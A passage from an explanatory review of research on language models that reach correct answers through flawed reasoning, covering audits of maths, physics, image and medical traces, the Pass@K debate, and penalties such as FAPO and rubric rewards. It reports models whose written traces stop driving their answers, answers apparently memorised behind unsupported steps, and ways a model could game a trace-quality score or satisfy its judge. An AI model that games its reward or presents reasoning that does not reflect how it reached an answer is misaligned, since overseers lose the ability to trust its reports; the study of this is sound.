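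In the researchers' hand-labelled sample, 152 of this model's 403 correct answers (38%) came with flawed reasoning. If about a third of those were clearly lucky, as in the table, about one in eight correct answers was clearly lucky. The rate of flawed reasoning among correct answers again depended on the problems. In a larger sample that also included a model trained with a different reward, it was 14% on MATH, 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC (an easier American competition) and 53% on OlympiadBench.

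One of the model's solutions looks ordinary but reaches the right answer by coincidence. The problem describes a process that reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model treated each of the three operations as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because every second round returns the point to where it was. The same method would get this problem right every time, but it would fail if the point had reached (−7, −1) after four rounds. It would then give (−7, 3), although the correct starting point would still be (−7, −1).

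Miracle steps are the strangest type of flawed positive, because it isn't clear where the right answer came from. In one trace, the model solves a wrong equation, gets $x = -827$, and gives the correct value of 73 in the next line. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model had access to some answers without reasoning. To check, they made it write only a final answer and looked for the right one among its 64 most likely answers. They found it for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had produced miracle steps and 63% for problems with other types of flawed positive.

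Having the right answer among 64 candidates is a much weaker achievement than being able to pick it out. Still, AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The researchers think the model had probably memorised some answers during pre-training, though they describe the evidence as correlational. The table has only 21 miracle steps, so the gap between 83% and 63% is suggestive at best. The researchers also compared flawed traces only with each other, so the test doesn't show whether the model could produce answers this way just as often for problems it solved soundly. If memory is the explanation, some of these answers were reliable even though the written reasoning didn't support them.

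Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of the time on 32 questions, with one attempt at each. People judged the reasoning.

| Model | Correct answers | Flawed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

These rates are almost useless for estimating how often the models reason badly in general, because the researchers chose questions that flawed reasoning was known to answer correctly. Their small model had answered each question correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but every correct answer had come with flawed reasoning. One question involves two rectangles with four corners on a line, and all four models overlooked that the corners could come in a different order. o4-mini also tended to leave out steps, which made its reasoning hard to judge and may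 have inflated its rate.

### Frontier models on hard physics

The best evidence on recent models comes from a physics audit, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026). It drew on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions, keeping only those that required several steps of physical reasoning and excluding multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution, in numbered steps, to each of 79 questions. Of the 237 traces, 154 had a correct answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained an error.

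An error was any false claim about the problem, the physics or maths, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. A model could try an approach and abandon it without penalty, but a false statement counted even if the model later corrected it. Omitting a derivation didn't count as an error, provided the claim wasn't false. This standard is stricter about slips than some of the maths audits, but more lenient about missing steps.

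The researchers then sorted the 24 errors by how they related to the answer:

- Eight occurred in exploratory working, or the model repaired them before its conclusion. One model gave the rank of a matrix as 1 and several steps later calculated it properly.
- Seven were in supplementary claims that the question hadn't asked for. One model misdescribed the phase of a wave when the question was about its amplitude.
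- Seven were numerical or algebraic errors that didn't change the result. One model included the same spurious factor, either 1 or −1, in two places, and multiplying the two always gives 1.
- Two were substantive, meaning that the argument for the answer failed.

Only two of the 154 correct answers, or 1.3%, were clearly lucky. One question was about a mute on a violin's bridge and asked, among other things, whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but the frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. The other question came from a theory with extra dimensions and asked how many of certain values lie below 14. The model's solution wrongly treated the values above zero as identical pairs. Two of them are close but different, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right. Both questions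 had few plausible answers, so a bad argument had a fair chance of reaching the correct one.

The seven errors that didn't change the result are harder to classify. The spurious factor cancels whatever its value, so that error looks more like a harmless slip than like cancelling digits. But the derivation still contains false equations. Counting all seven as lucky would raise the rate to 9 in 154, or about 6%. Because the lower count rests on only two cases, the true rate for questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 5%.

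The labels behind these counts are also uncertain. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all of them, with GPT-5.5 arguing against its verdicts. The physicists and the models agreed on whether a trace contained an error 79% of the time. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51% of the time. The lead author settled disagreements, including those on 16 of the 24 flawed positives, without knowing which side had proposed which label. In an earlier pilot, the human labellers disagreed mainly about how to treat exploratory reasoning. A third of these 24 errors were exploratory or repaired. The labellers also had the reference answers, which may have made them less alert to subtle errors in traces with correct answers.

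Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or made no physical sense. They corrected or removed these questions before counting. A developer who trained on the original answers would sometimes reward a trace for reproducing a mistake, and counts of flawed positives don't include such cases.

### Questions about images

In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used models to label flaws on a much larger scale. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images, on a mixture of picture questions and maths problems with diagrams. A larger model compared each response with a full reference solution, and a still larger one confirmed its rejections. Of about 230,000 responses, 8.9% had the right answer but flawed reasoning. By the paper's figures, that is about 15% of the responses with right answers.

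People inspected 1,000 of the flagged responses and confirmed a reasoning error or an invented detail in 95.8%. The flags are therefore mostly right, but this check doesn't measure how many flaws went unflagged. In one example, a model asked to count the horses in a picture overlooked one, described another behind a nonexistent fence, and correctly answered four. This can easily happen with counting questions, because missing one object and inventing another leaves the total unchanged.

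### Why the rates differ so much

The table shows how five of the audits treated gaps and harmless errors. All the rates are shares of correct answers.

| Audit | Problems | Do missing justifications count? | Do harmless errors count? | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | School maths | No | Yes | 3.4–19.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | School to olympiad maths | Yes | Yes | 3.5–51.8% |
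| Guo and colleagues | Competition maths | Yes | Yes | 50.4% |
| Mang and colleagues | Competition maths | Yes | Some | 38% |
| Yeadon and colleagues, any false claim | Hard physics | No | Yes | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues, failed arguments only | Hard physics | No | No | 1.3% |

Comparing rates across audits is risky because the audits differ in many ways at once. Comparisons within a single audit are more informative, and the largest effects come from whether harmless errors count and how hard the problems are. Excluding harmless errors cut the physics rate by a factor of twelve on the same traces. With the definition of an error held fixed, Zheng and colleagues' rate rose about fifteenfold from school problems to the hardest olympiad set. The strictness of labelling also matters, since Uesato and colleagues' highest rate changes fourfold depending on whether one labeller or both must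 object.

The relevant measure of difficulty is probably how hard a problem is for the model attempting it. The physics questions were very hard for people, but the three models answered 65% of them correctly. This fits the study by Rao and colleagues, in which mathematicians rejected more of Qwen3-8B's correct answers on problems where the model had needed more attempts.

How often correct answers come with flawed reasoning also depends on the form of the answer. Many olympiad problems ask for all the solutions to an equation, and a model can often find them by trying small numbers. The difficult part is proving that there are no others, which an answer check doesn't test. That may be why none of the 13 correct IMO answers came with sound reasoning. By contrast, in a long physics calculation with a single numerical result, an error usually changes the number, so the trace fails the check.

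There is only limited evidence that stronger models explain the low physics rate. GPT-5 did much better than o4-mini on the 32 selected questions, but Zheng and colleagues found no model in their set with a notably higher rate than the rest. The physics audit used newer models, a different subject, answers that were harder to guess and a more lenient rule about gaps, and any of these could have lowered its rate. A fair test would give old and new models the same questions and have the same people label the reasoning from both.

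For training, the most useful number is the chance that a flawed trace passes the answer filter, $b$ in the filtering formula, which the audits let us estimate roughly. In the physics study, 83 traces had wrong answers and two had right answers without a valid argument, so 2 of the 85 flawed traces passed and $b$ is about 0.02. In Guo and colleagues' study, 29 traces had wrong answers and 59 had right answers but reasoning that the students rejected, so $b$ is 59 out of 88, or 0.67, by their strict standard. Every trace the students judged sound had the right answer, so $a$ is 1. Filtering would therefore multiply the odds of soundness by about 40 in the physics study but only by 1.5 in Guo and colleagues' study. It would achieve nothing on the latter's IMO problems, because none of those traces were sound.

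These figures are averages over many problems, and $b$ can be far higher on a single problem. All but the image audit examined the output of fully trained models. A low rate in such a model could mean that lucky traces were always rare, or that they were common early in training and training removed them.

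## Whether flawed reasoning becomes rarer during training

To find out whether training makes flawed reasoning rarer, researchers have to compare the same model's traces before and after training, or at several points during it. Several groups have done this and reached different conclusions.

### The dispute over Pass@K

The measurements grew out of an argument about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with an outcome reward. For maths, they started from base models, which have only learned to predict text. They measured Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts at a problem has the correct answer.

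The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model quicker at finding some of the solutions it could already reach, but makes it lose others. Their paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

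Luck can greatly inflate Pass@K. A program that guessed AIME answers at random from the 1,000 possible ones would have a Pass@1 of 0.1% but a Pass@1024 of 64%.

Yue and colleagues checked for this problem by hand. They took the hardest problems that each model had solved, those with an accuracy above zero but below 5%, and read every trace with a correct answer. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case. This suggests that most of the base models' late successes were not due to luck, although six problems are very few. Luck is also unlikely to explain why the base models overtook the trained ones in programming, because a program will rarely pass a full set of tests by accident.

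Wen and colleagues replied that on hard maths problems many of the late successes are flawed. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if its answer and its trace are both correct. Suppose a model writes $G$ traces for a problem, $C$ of them have the correct answer, and $D$ of those are also sound. Then

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}} \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

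Each fraction is the chance that $K$ traces drawn from the $G$ include no successful trace. If 4 of 16 traces have the right answer and only one of those 4 also has sound reasoning, Pass@4 is 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

Wen and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after outcome-reward training on about 17,000 maths problems. An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek judged each trace three times. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model again caught up with the trained model in Pass@K, but it stayed clearly behind in CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

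The new measure excludes solutions like one that the base model gave to an AIME 2024 problem. Each corner of an octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. The model counted 20, 40 and 46 colourings that work with two, three and four blue corners. The correct counts are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the final answer was right. The three errors seem unlikely to have cancelled by chance, and the model may have memorised the answer, as Mang and colleagues suspected other models had.

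The new measure made less difference on the other tests. The base model could already solve most of MATH-500 and AMC23 with sound reasoning within a few attempts, and on Minerva the trained model was no better than the base model by either measure. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to the training data, which contained only maths problems with whole-number answers.

The result also depends on the judge. Its instructions list missing steps as a fault, so it may have rejected some base-model traces for being terse rather than wrong. Leniency is a less likely explanation for the gap, because at large $K$ one accepted trace among 1,024 attempts is enough to count a problem as solved, so occasionally accepting a flawed trace would have helped the base model.

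Wen and colleagues added programming tests in the version of their paper published in 2026. They compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces with a version that had also received outcome-reward training. The latter stayed ahead on most editions of the LiveCodeBench programming test with up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with other models. Luck plays almost no part in these tests, so the starting model and training details must also matter. Wen and colleagues seem to be right that Pass@K overstates what base models can do on hard problems with short answers, but this doesn't settle the wider argument about new abilities.

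### The share of sound traces during training

CoT-Pass@K depends on accuracy as well as soundness, so the share of correct answers that come with a sound trace is a more direct measure of lucky reasoning. Wen and colleagues tracked this share while repeating the DAPO training run on Qwen2.5-32B. Their run reached about 44% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with the 50% that the original developers reported. Before training, they had the base model attempt each problem 64 times and called a problem easy if at least one answer was right.

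The average sound share rose steadily from the earliest steps on both easy and hard problems. The improvement carried over to problems outside the training set, and CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 rose noticeably within 20 steps. This fits the paper's theorem that GRPO favours sound traces on average when they reach the correct answer more often than flawed ones.

But after 180 steps, when the model was answering most of the easy problems correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning. Judging by accuracy alone, someone would have thought the model had mastered these problems. On hard problems, too, accuracy rose faster than the share of sound reasoning.

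On the easy problems, a likely reason is that GRPO gives no training signal on a problem once every attempt at it reaches the correct answer. Any further improvement in the model's reasoning on that problem has to come from training on other problems.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found that flawed reasoning did not become rarer among correct answers during training. Before training, they used Qwen3-32B to judge traces with correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, and found flaws in 20% to 40% of them. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct answers stayed at about 30%.

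Even if flawed positives stay a constant share of correct answers, flawed reasoning becomes more common as accuracy rises. Suppose that share is 30% and accuracy rises from 20% to 60%. Out of 100 attempts, the model would first produce 14 sound solutions and 6 flawed positives, and later 42 and 18, so both would triple. This is roughly the expected result if the reward treats the two alike and neither kind has an advantage on other problems.

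Flawed positives did not become rarer in the real training run, though Ding and colleagues had some reason to expect that they would. When the researchers grouped problems by how often a model solved them, flawed positives were common among the problems it rarely solved and much less common among those it usually solved. They treated the groups as an approximation of successive stages of learning. But the groups contained different problems, and a problem that is easy for a model from the start may differ from one that it has learned to answer through rewards.

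### Why the two measurements might disagree

The disagreement is more likely to come from the models than from the training data, because both groups used the DAPO problems. Wen and colleagues trained a general model with 32 billion parameters, while Ding and colleagues got their flat 30% from a specialised maths model with 7 billion.

Ding and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B, which Wen and colleagues had used. After ordinary outcome-reward training, their judge found flawed reasoning in 15.5% of the model's correct answers on AIME 2024, 10.9% on AIME 2025, and 45.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. People who checked 20 correct answers from each test found flaws in 4, 1 and 10 of them, which agrees reasonably well with the judge. The AIME rates are well below 30%, so the larger model may reason better. But these rates were measured at the end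 of training and on different problems, so they don't show whether the share had fallen.

The mix of solved problems can also hide an improvement. In the made-up example below, the model attempts equal numbers of easy and hard problems.

| Problems | Accuracy before | Flawed share before | Accuracy after | Flawed share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 20% | 90% | 15% |
| Hard | 2% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
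| All | 26% | 22% | 70% | 28% |

The share of correct answers reached by flawed reasoning falls on both easy and hard problems but rises overall, because many more of the correct answers now come from hard problems, where flawed reasoning is more common. Wen and colleagues reduced this effect by reporting easy and hard problems separately and by averaging over problems rather than traces.

The judges differed as well, and both made mistakes. Ding and colleagues tested several judges on traces that people had labelled. Qwen3-32B caught 91% of the flawed positives, but about 15% of the traces it flagged were fine. Some smaller judges were much too strict and flagged traces for things like unsimplified fractions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 98% of the flawed positives, but 31% of its flags were wrong.

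If a judge's error rates stayed the same throughout training, a change in the share of flawed traces would look smaller but would still be visible. For example, if the judge flags 90% of flawed traces and 10% of sound ones, a real fall from 40% to 20% shows up as a fall from 42% to 26%. The judge could create or conceal a trend only if its error rates changed as the traces changed, which could happen. If training makes a model write out more of its steps, a judge that penalises missing steps will report better reasoning even if the model makes as many invalid inferences as before.

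The difference in models seems the most likely explanation, but each curve comes from a single training run. Having both judges mark the traces from both runs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the judging.

### Whether training makes the trace matter more

An outcome reward can influence reasoning only if the reasoning affects the answer. Yu and colleagues tested whether training strengthens that connection, using two measures they devised.

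The causal importance of reasoning is how much the model's answer depends on its trace. They cut the trace off after each token in turn, made the model answer at once, and recorded how probable its eventual answer was at that point. If $p_k$ is that probability after the first $k$ tokens and $p_T$ is the probability after the whole trace of $T$ tokens, then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

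Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the two probabilities of giving that answer. A score near zero means the model's answer was practically fixed before the reasoning began. The score is high if the answer becomes likely only near the end of the trace.

Reasoning is sufficient if another reader could get the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from each trace and gave the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The trace scored 1 if the second model reached the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

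Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. A trace that cancels the sixes in 16/64 could score well on both, because the model may rely on the cancelling and a reader who follows it will also get 1/4. Low scores indicate that the trace has little to do with the answer or is too vague to follow.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On a task that involved rearranging numbers in a grid, the model's answers improved while its traces shrank to a vague plan. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", which it had copied from the instructions.

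So training weakened the connection on about half of the tasks. Traces that mattered at the start tended to keep mattering. Among the 40 tasks, the improvements were reliable only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. In a separate test on hard competition problems from the MATH set, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The results also varied with model size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks, while the traces of a 7-billion-parameter model generally became easier to follow.

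To test whether the model needed to reason, Yu and colleagues trained more copies of it to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the copies that reasoned were about 5 points less accurate on average than those that didn't. On tasks where at least one score was higher, the copies that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. When both scores were low, therefore, the model seems to have learned to do the task without written reasoning.

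On such tasks, the outcome reward hardly affects the quality of the reasoning. If the trace doesn't affect the answer, sound and flawed traces will usually reach the right answer equally often. In the filtering formula, $a$ then equals $b$, and selection doesn't change how common sound traces are. This may be one reason maths gives better results than puzzles, since a small model can't do much hard maths without writing it down.

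Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The simpler is to fine-tune the model on some good traces before reinforcement learning. They tested this on eight tasks where both scores had ended near zero, using traces by o3-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, without training the model on the answers. With no such traces, sufficiency fell below 0.1 during reinforcement learning. It reached about 0.65 with 64 traces and about 0.75 with 512. Causal importance rose to about 0.4 with either number, compared with 0.05 without traces. Accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

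The other remedy adds one of the two scores to the outcome reward. Rewarding either score generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also scored the traces with any restatement of the question removed. The improvement remained. The extra reward didn't reliably improve accuracy on tasks the model could hardly do to begin with.

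These remedies make a trace more informative about how the model reached its answer, which would help people find errors in the trace. But they don't reward valid reasoning, so a model could score well on both measures with an invalid argument that is clear and influences its answer.

### Better answers and worse reasoning in medicine

Imitation can also improve a model's answers while making its reasoning worse. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, 2026) had a strong model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write traces for 10,178 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They kept two traces with correct answers for each question and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate them. Distillation usually filters another model's traces by their answers in this way.

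This worked by the usual measures. On 1,273 test questions, the student's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1% when the student answered each question 64 times and only its most common answer counted. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely, with the average gap between the two falling from 0.096 to 0.034.

Jiang and colleagues then had another model, Kimi-K2.6, check the facts in each step of one trace per question. They gave it the question, the correct answer and a single step, and told it to ignore how confident or fluent the step sounded. The share of steps with an error rose by an average of 16.1 percentage points per question, and from 30.6% to 50.3% when all steps were pooled.

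The errors also appeared on questions that the student got right. On the 784 questions answered correctly both before and after training, a gap of 12.1 points remained. In one of these traces, the trained student confused impaired urine dilution with impaired urine concentration while ruling out a wrong option, but still chose the right one. An answer filter would keep that trace, although the mistake may well be harmless if the case for the right option doesn't depend on it. The audit counted all factual errors and didn't separate harmless ones from those that left the answer unsupported.

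Two clinical experts labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. They agreed on 82% of the steps and found increases of 13.0 and 12.9 points. They marked a smaller share of steps wrong than the judge did, about 36% for the trained student, so the direction of the change is much better established than the exact rates. Two other model judges found increases of 8 to 14 points. The increase was still 14.2 points when Kimi-K2.6 couldn't see the correct answer.

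The student's improvement seems to have come mostly from favoring answers it already produced in some attempts. In the vote over 64 attempts, training turned 159 wrong answers into right ones and 40 right answers into wrong ones. In 123 of the 159 cases, the right answer had come second in the vote before training. This resembles Yue and colleagues' account of reinforcement learning, in which training mostly brings out answers the model could already reach.

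The student didn't simply copy its teacher's mistakes. The same judge flagged errors in only 17.3% of the steps in the teacher's traces, a smaller share than in the student's traces before or after training. Jiang and colleagues attribute the increase to the student learning to write like an expert without having the knowledge to get each claim right. The error rate rose less, to 41.1%, in a student that learned from a weaker teacher, which also suggests that flaws in the training traces were not the main cause.

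The effect depended on the student and the subject. The table gives accuracy for a single answer per question. All the medical rows except the first come from samples of 500 questions.

| Student | Questions | Accuracy | Steps with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Medical exam | 72.9% → 76.3% | 30.6% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Medical exam | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Medical exam | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
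| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical exam | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Medical exam | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | School science | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | School maths | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |

The effect almost disappeared in school science, where explanations are short and closely tied to the answer. It was much smaller in school maths than in medicine, and the teacher's maths steps contained more errors than the untrained student's. Mistral-7B, the weakest student, improved in both respects, perhaps because it still had a lot of medicine to learn from the traces. That improvement is uncertain because the judge gave no verdict on 15% of Mistral's steps after training, compared with almost none before, and counting those steps as errors would cancel the gain.

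### Whether lucky traces caused the changes

None of these before-and-after comparisons can show that rewarding lucky traces made the reasoning better or worse, because training changes a model's style, trace length and knowledge all at once. Ding and colleagues' flat 30% could mean that lucky traces kept reinforcing themselves, or that the reward didn't change bad habits the model had from earlier training, since both explanations predict the same curve.

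In the medical study, the student's errors might have increased even if every training trace had been flawless, because it could still have learned to make expert-sounding claims without the knowledge to support them. A rise in the share of traces with sound reasoning shows that lucky traces didn't overwhelm the sound ones in that run, but they may still have slowed the rise.

Jiang and colleagues came closest to testing the cause when they retrained the medical student without the 4.3% of traces that the teacher had written after seeing the correct option. The teacher was shown the answer because it kept getting those questions wrong, and reasoning written to support a known answer may well be unsound. Leaving these traces out reduced the increase in step errors from 16.0 to 11.8 points on the first 500 test questions, a large effect for so few traces. But no one checked which of them were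 lucky, and they came from the questions the teacher found hardest, so the difficulty of the questions may also have contributed.

A proper test requires training two copies of a model on the same problems in the same way, except that one gets no credit for lucky traces. Ding and colleagues ran a comparison close to this, in which they penalized one copy for flawed positives.

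## Experiments that remove or penalise flawed traces

Ding and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using Qwen3-32B to check the traces that reached correct answers. They gave flawed traces the same reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first than one rewarded for correct answers alone, but it became more accurate on AIME 2024. They then built FAPO (Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization), which penalises flawed traces less heavily and uses a smaller, faster checker.

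### Penalising flawed positives

To make training data for the checker, Ding and colleagues collected traces with correct answers from a range of Llama and Qwen models and had Qwen3-32B find the first error in each. They ran it three times per trace and kept the trace only if all three runs agreed. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on this data.

A checker that only outputs "flawed" or "sound" can also be right by luck, so its reward depends on where it places the error too. A correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1. When the checker correctly calls a trace flawed, it loses

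$$\frac{|\hat{t} - t^*|}{n}$$

where $\hat{t}$ is the step it names, $t^*$ is the step Qwen3-32B named and $n$ is the number of steps. If the error is in step 3 of 10 and the checker names step 7, it earns 0.6. On traces that people had labelled, the finished checker caught 91.4% of the flawed positives, and 87.5% of its flags were right. Both figures are slightly better than those of the much larger Qwen3-32B.

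FAPO gives a sound trace a reward of 1, a wrong answer −1 and a flawed positive $1-\lambda$. The default $\lambda$ is 1, so a flawed positive gets 0. GRPO then calculates advantages as usual. If $\alpha$ is the share of sound traces in a group and $\beta$ the share of wrong answers, training discourages flawed positives when

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \frac{2}{\lambda} - 1$$

With $\lambda = 1$, flawed positives get a negative advantage once sound traces outnumber wrong answers. Suppose a group of eight has one sound trace, two flawed positives and five wrong answers. Their advantages are +2.12, +0.71 and −0.71, so training still reinforces the flawed positives, though less than the sound trace. If the same problem later produces five sound traces, two flawed positives and one wrong answer, the advantages are +0.71, −0.71 and −2.12.

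The penalty also provides a training signal when every answer in a group is right. If a group has six sound traces and two flawed positives, an outcome reward alone makes every advantage zero, while FAPO gives the sound traces +0.58 and the flawed ones −1.73.

The table compares two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, one trained with an outcome reward and one with FAPO. The flawed share is the percentage of correct answers in which Qwen3-32B found flawed reasoning.

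| Test | Accuracy, outcome reward | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, outcome reward | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Each AIME gain amounts to only about one problem in 30, but FAPO was ahead at nearly every checkpoint during training. It also scored 33.6% against 28.6% on a programming test, although the training problems were all maths.

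The accuracy gains depend only on the answer key, but the fall in the flawed share is less certain because Qwen3-32B both labelled the checker's training data and judged the final traces. The FAPO model may partly have learned to produce traces that Qwen3-32B accepts. People who checked 20 of its correct answers on each test found flaws in 2, 0 and 7, compared with 4, 1 and 10 for the other model. These counts also suggest that FAPO reduces flaws, but the samples are very small.

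The experiment doesn't isolate lucky traces. The checker's instructions are to find the earliest error, with no exception for errors that the model later repairs, so FAPO probably penalises many harmless errors too. Late in training, the FAPO model's traces became shorter than the other model's, which Ding and colleagues attribute to less reliance on self-correction. Some of the gain may therefore come from solving problems more directly.

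### Whether flawed positives are stepping stones

Ding and colleagues think that flawed positives are useful early in training, when the model can rarely write a sound solution, and harmful later. This is plausible because a flawed positive can contain a lot of good work. If a model sets up the right equation and then guesses the solution, rewarding the trace also reinforces the set-up.

Their main evidence is the slow start in the first experiment, where flawed positives counted as wrong answers. But AIME accuracy counts flawed positives as successes, so a model that has learned to guess well will seem to be learning faster even if its reasoning hasn't improved. Mistakes by the checker could also slow the start, since wrongly penalising a sound trace does more harm when sound traces are rare. Their other evidence compares problems the model rarely solved with those it usually solved, and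 doesn't track learning over time.

A further experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model suggests that any period in which flawed positives are useful is short. Ding and colleagues varied the reward for flawed positives, which changed the point at which training began to discourage them.

| Reward for a flawed positive | Training turns against them when | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as a sound trace) | Never | 32.1 |
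| 1/3 | Sound traces are twice as common as wrong answers | 34.6 |
| 0 (default) | Sound traces are as common as wrong answers | 36.8 |
| −1/3 | Sound traces are half as common as wrong answers | 39.6 |

The paper lists 1/3 and −1/3 as values of $\lambda$, which contradicts its formula, but they fit $1-\lambda$ exactly. Results improved as the penalty grew harsher. The comparison doesn't include a reward of −1, so it can't show whether it is best to reward flawed positives briefly or not at all. A direct test would reward flawed positives only in the first part of one run and never in another, then count the sound solutions at the end.

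### Scoring solutions against a rubric

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward entirely with marking schemes. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote one, worth 10 points, for each of about 9,000 training problems. The example scheme in its instructions, for a proof that four points form a square, gives one point for a workable strategy, six for calculating the necessary properties and three for linking them to the conclusion. The schemes had to accept any valid method and guard against the types of flaw the researchers had catalogued, for instance by requiring a general argument and not just a few examples. The researchers dropped problems on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the answer key.

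Gemini then used the schemes to mark a large number of solutions, and a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned to predict those marks. This model supplied the reward during training. Among solutions with correct answers, 17.6% of those it gave full marks had flawed reasoning, compared with 98.2% of those it gave zero.

Mang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with these rubric marks as the reward and another with an outcome reward. They measured Verified Pass@1024, which is CoT-Pass@K with 1,024 attempts and Gemini as the judge. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the outcome reward scored 26.7% (about 8 of 30 problems), and the one trained with the rubric reward scored 62.6% (about 19).

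Most of the 36-point increase in verified Pass@1024 came from finding more correct answers. The gap between ordinary and verified Pass@1024 narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points, so ordinary Pass@1024 rose from about 58% to about 84%. About 26 of the 36 points would therefore have appeared even if only the final answers had been checked. Better reasoning may have produced these extra correct answers, but the rubric changes more than the treatment of lucky traces. It also gives partial credit to good work that ends in a wrong answer, so the model can learn from a problem even when every attempt fails.

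Miracle steps, where the correct answer appears without any derivation, fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Cases where the model neglected a precondition, such as dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ is nonzero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the model wrote out more of its working and so had more chances to make mistakes.

These counts leave out flawed solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric. This probably makes the rubric-trained model look better than it is, because it was trained to get full marks. The human labels show a much smaller change. Among solutions with correct answers, people judged 251 sound and 152 flawed for the outcome-trained model, and 304 sound and 153 flawed for the rubric-trained model. The rubric-trained model produced more sound solutions from the same number of attempts, but the flawed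 share fell only from 38% to 33%, which could be due to chance.

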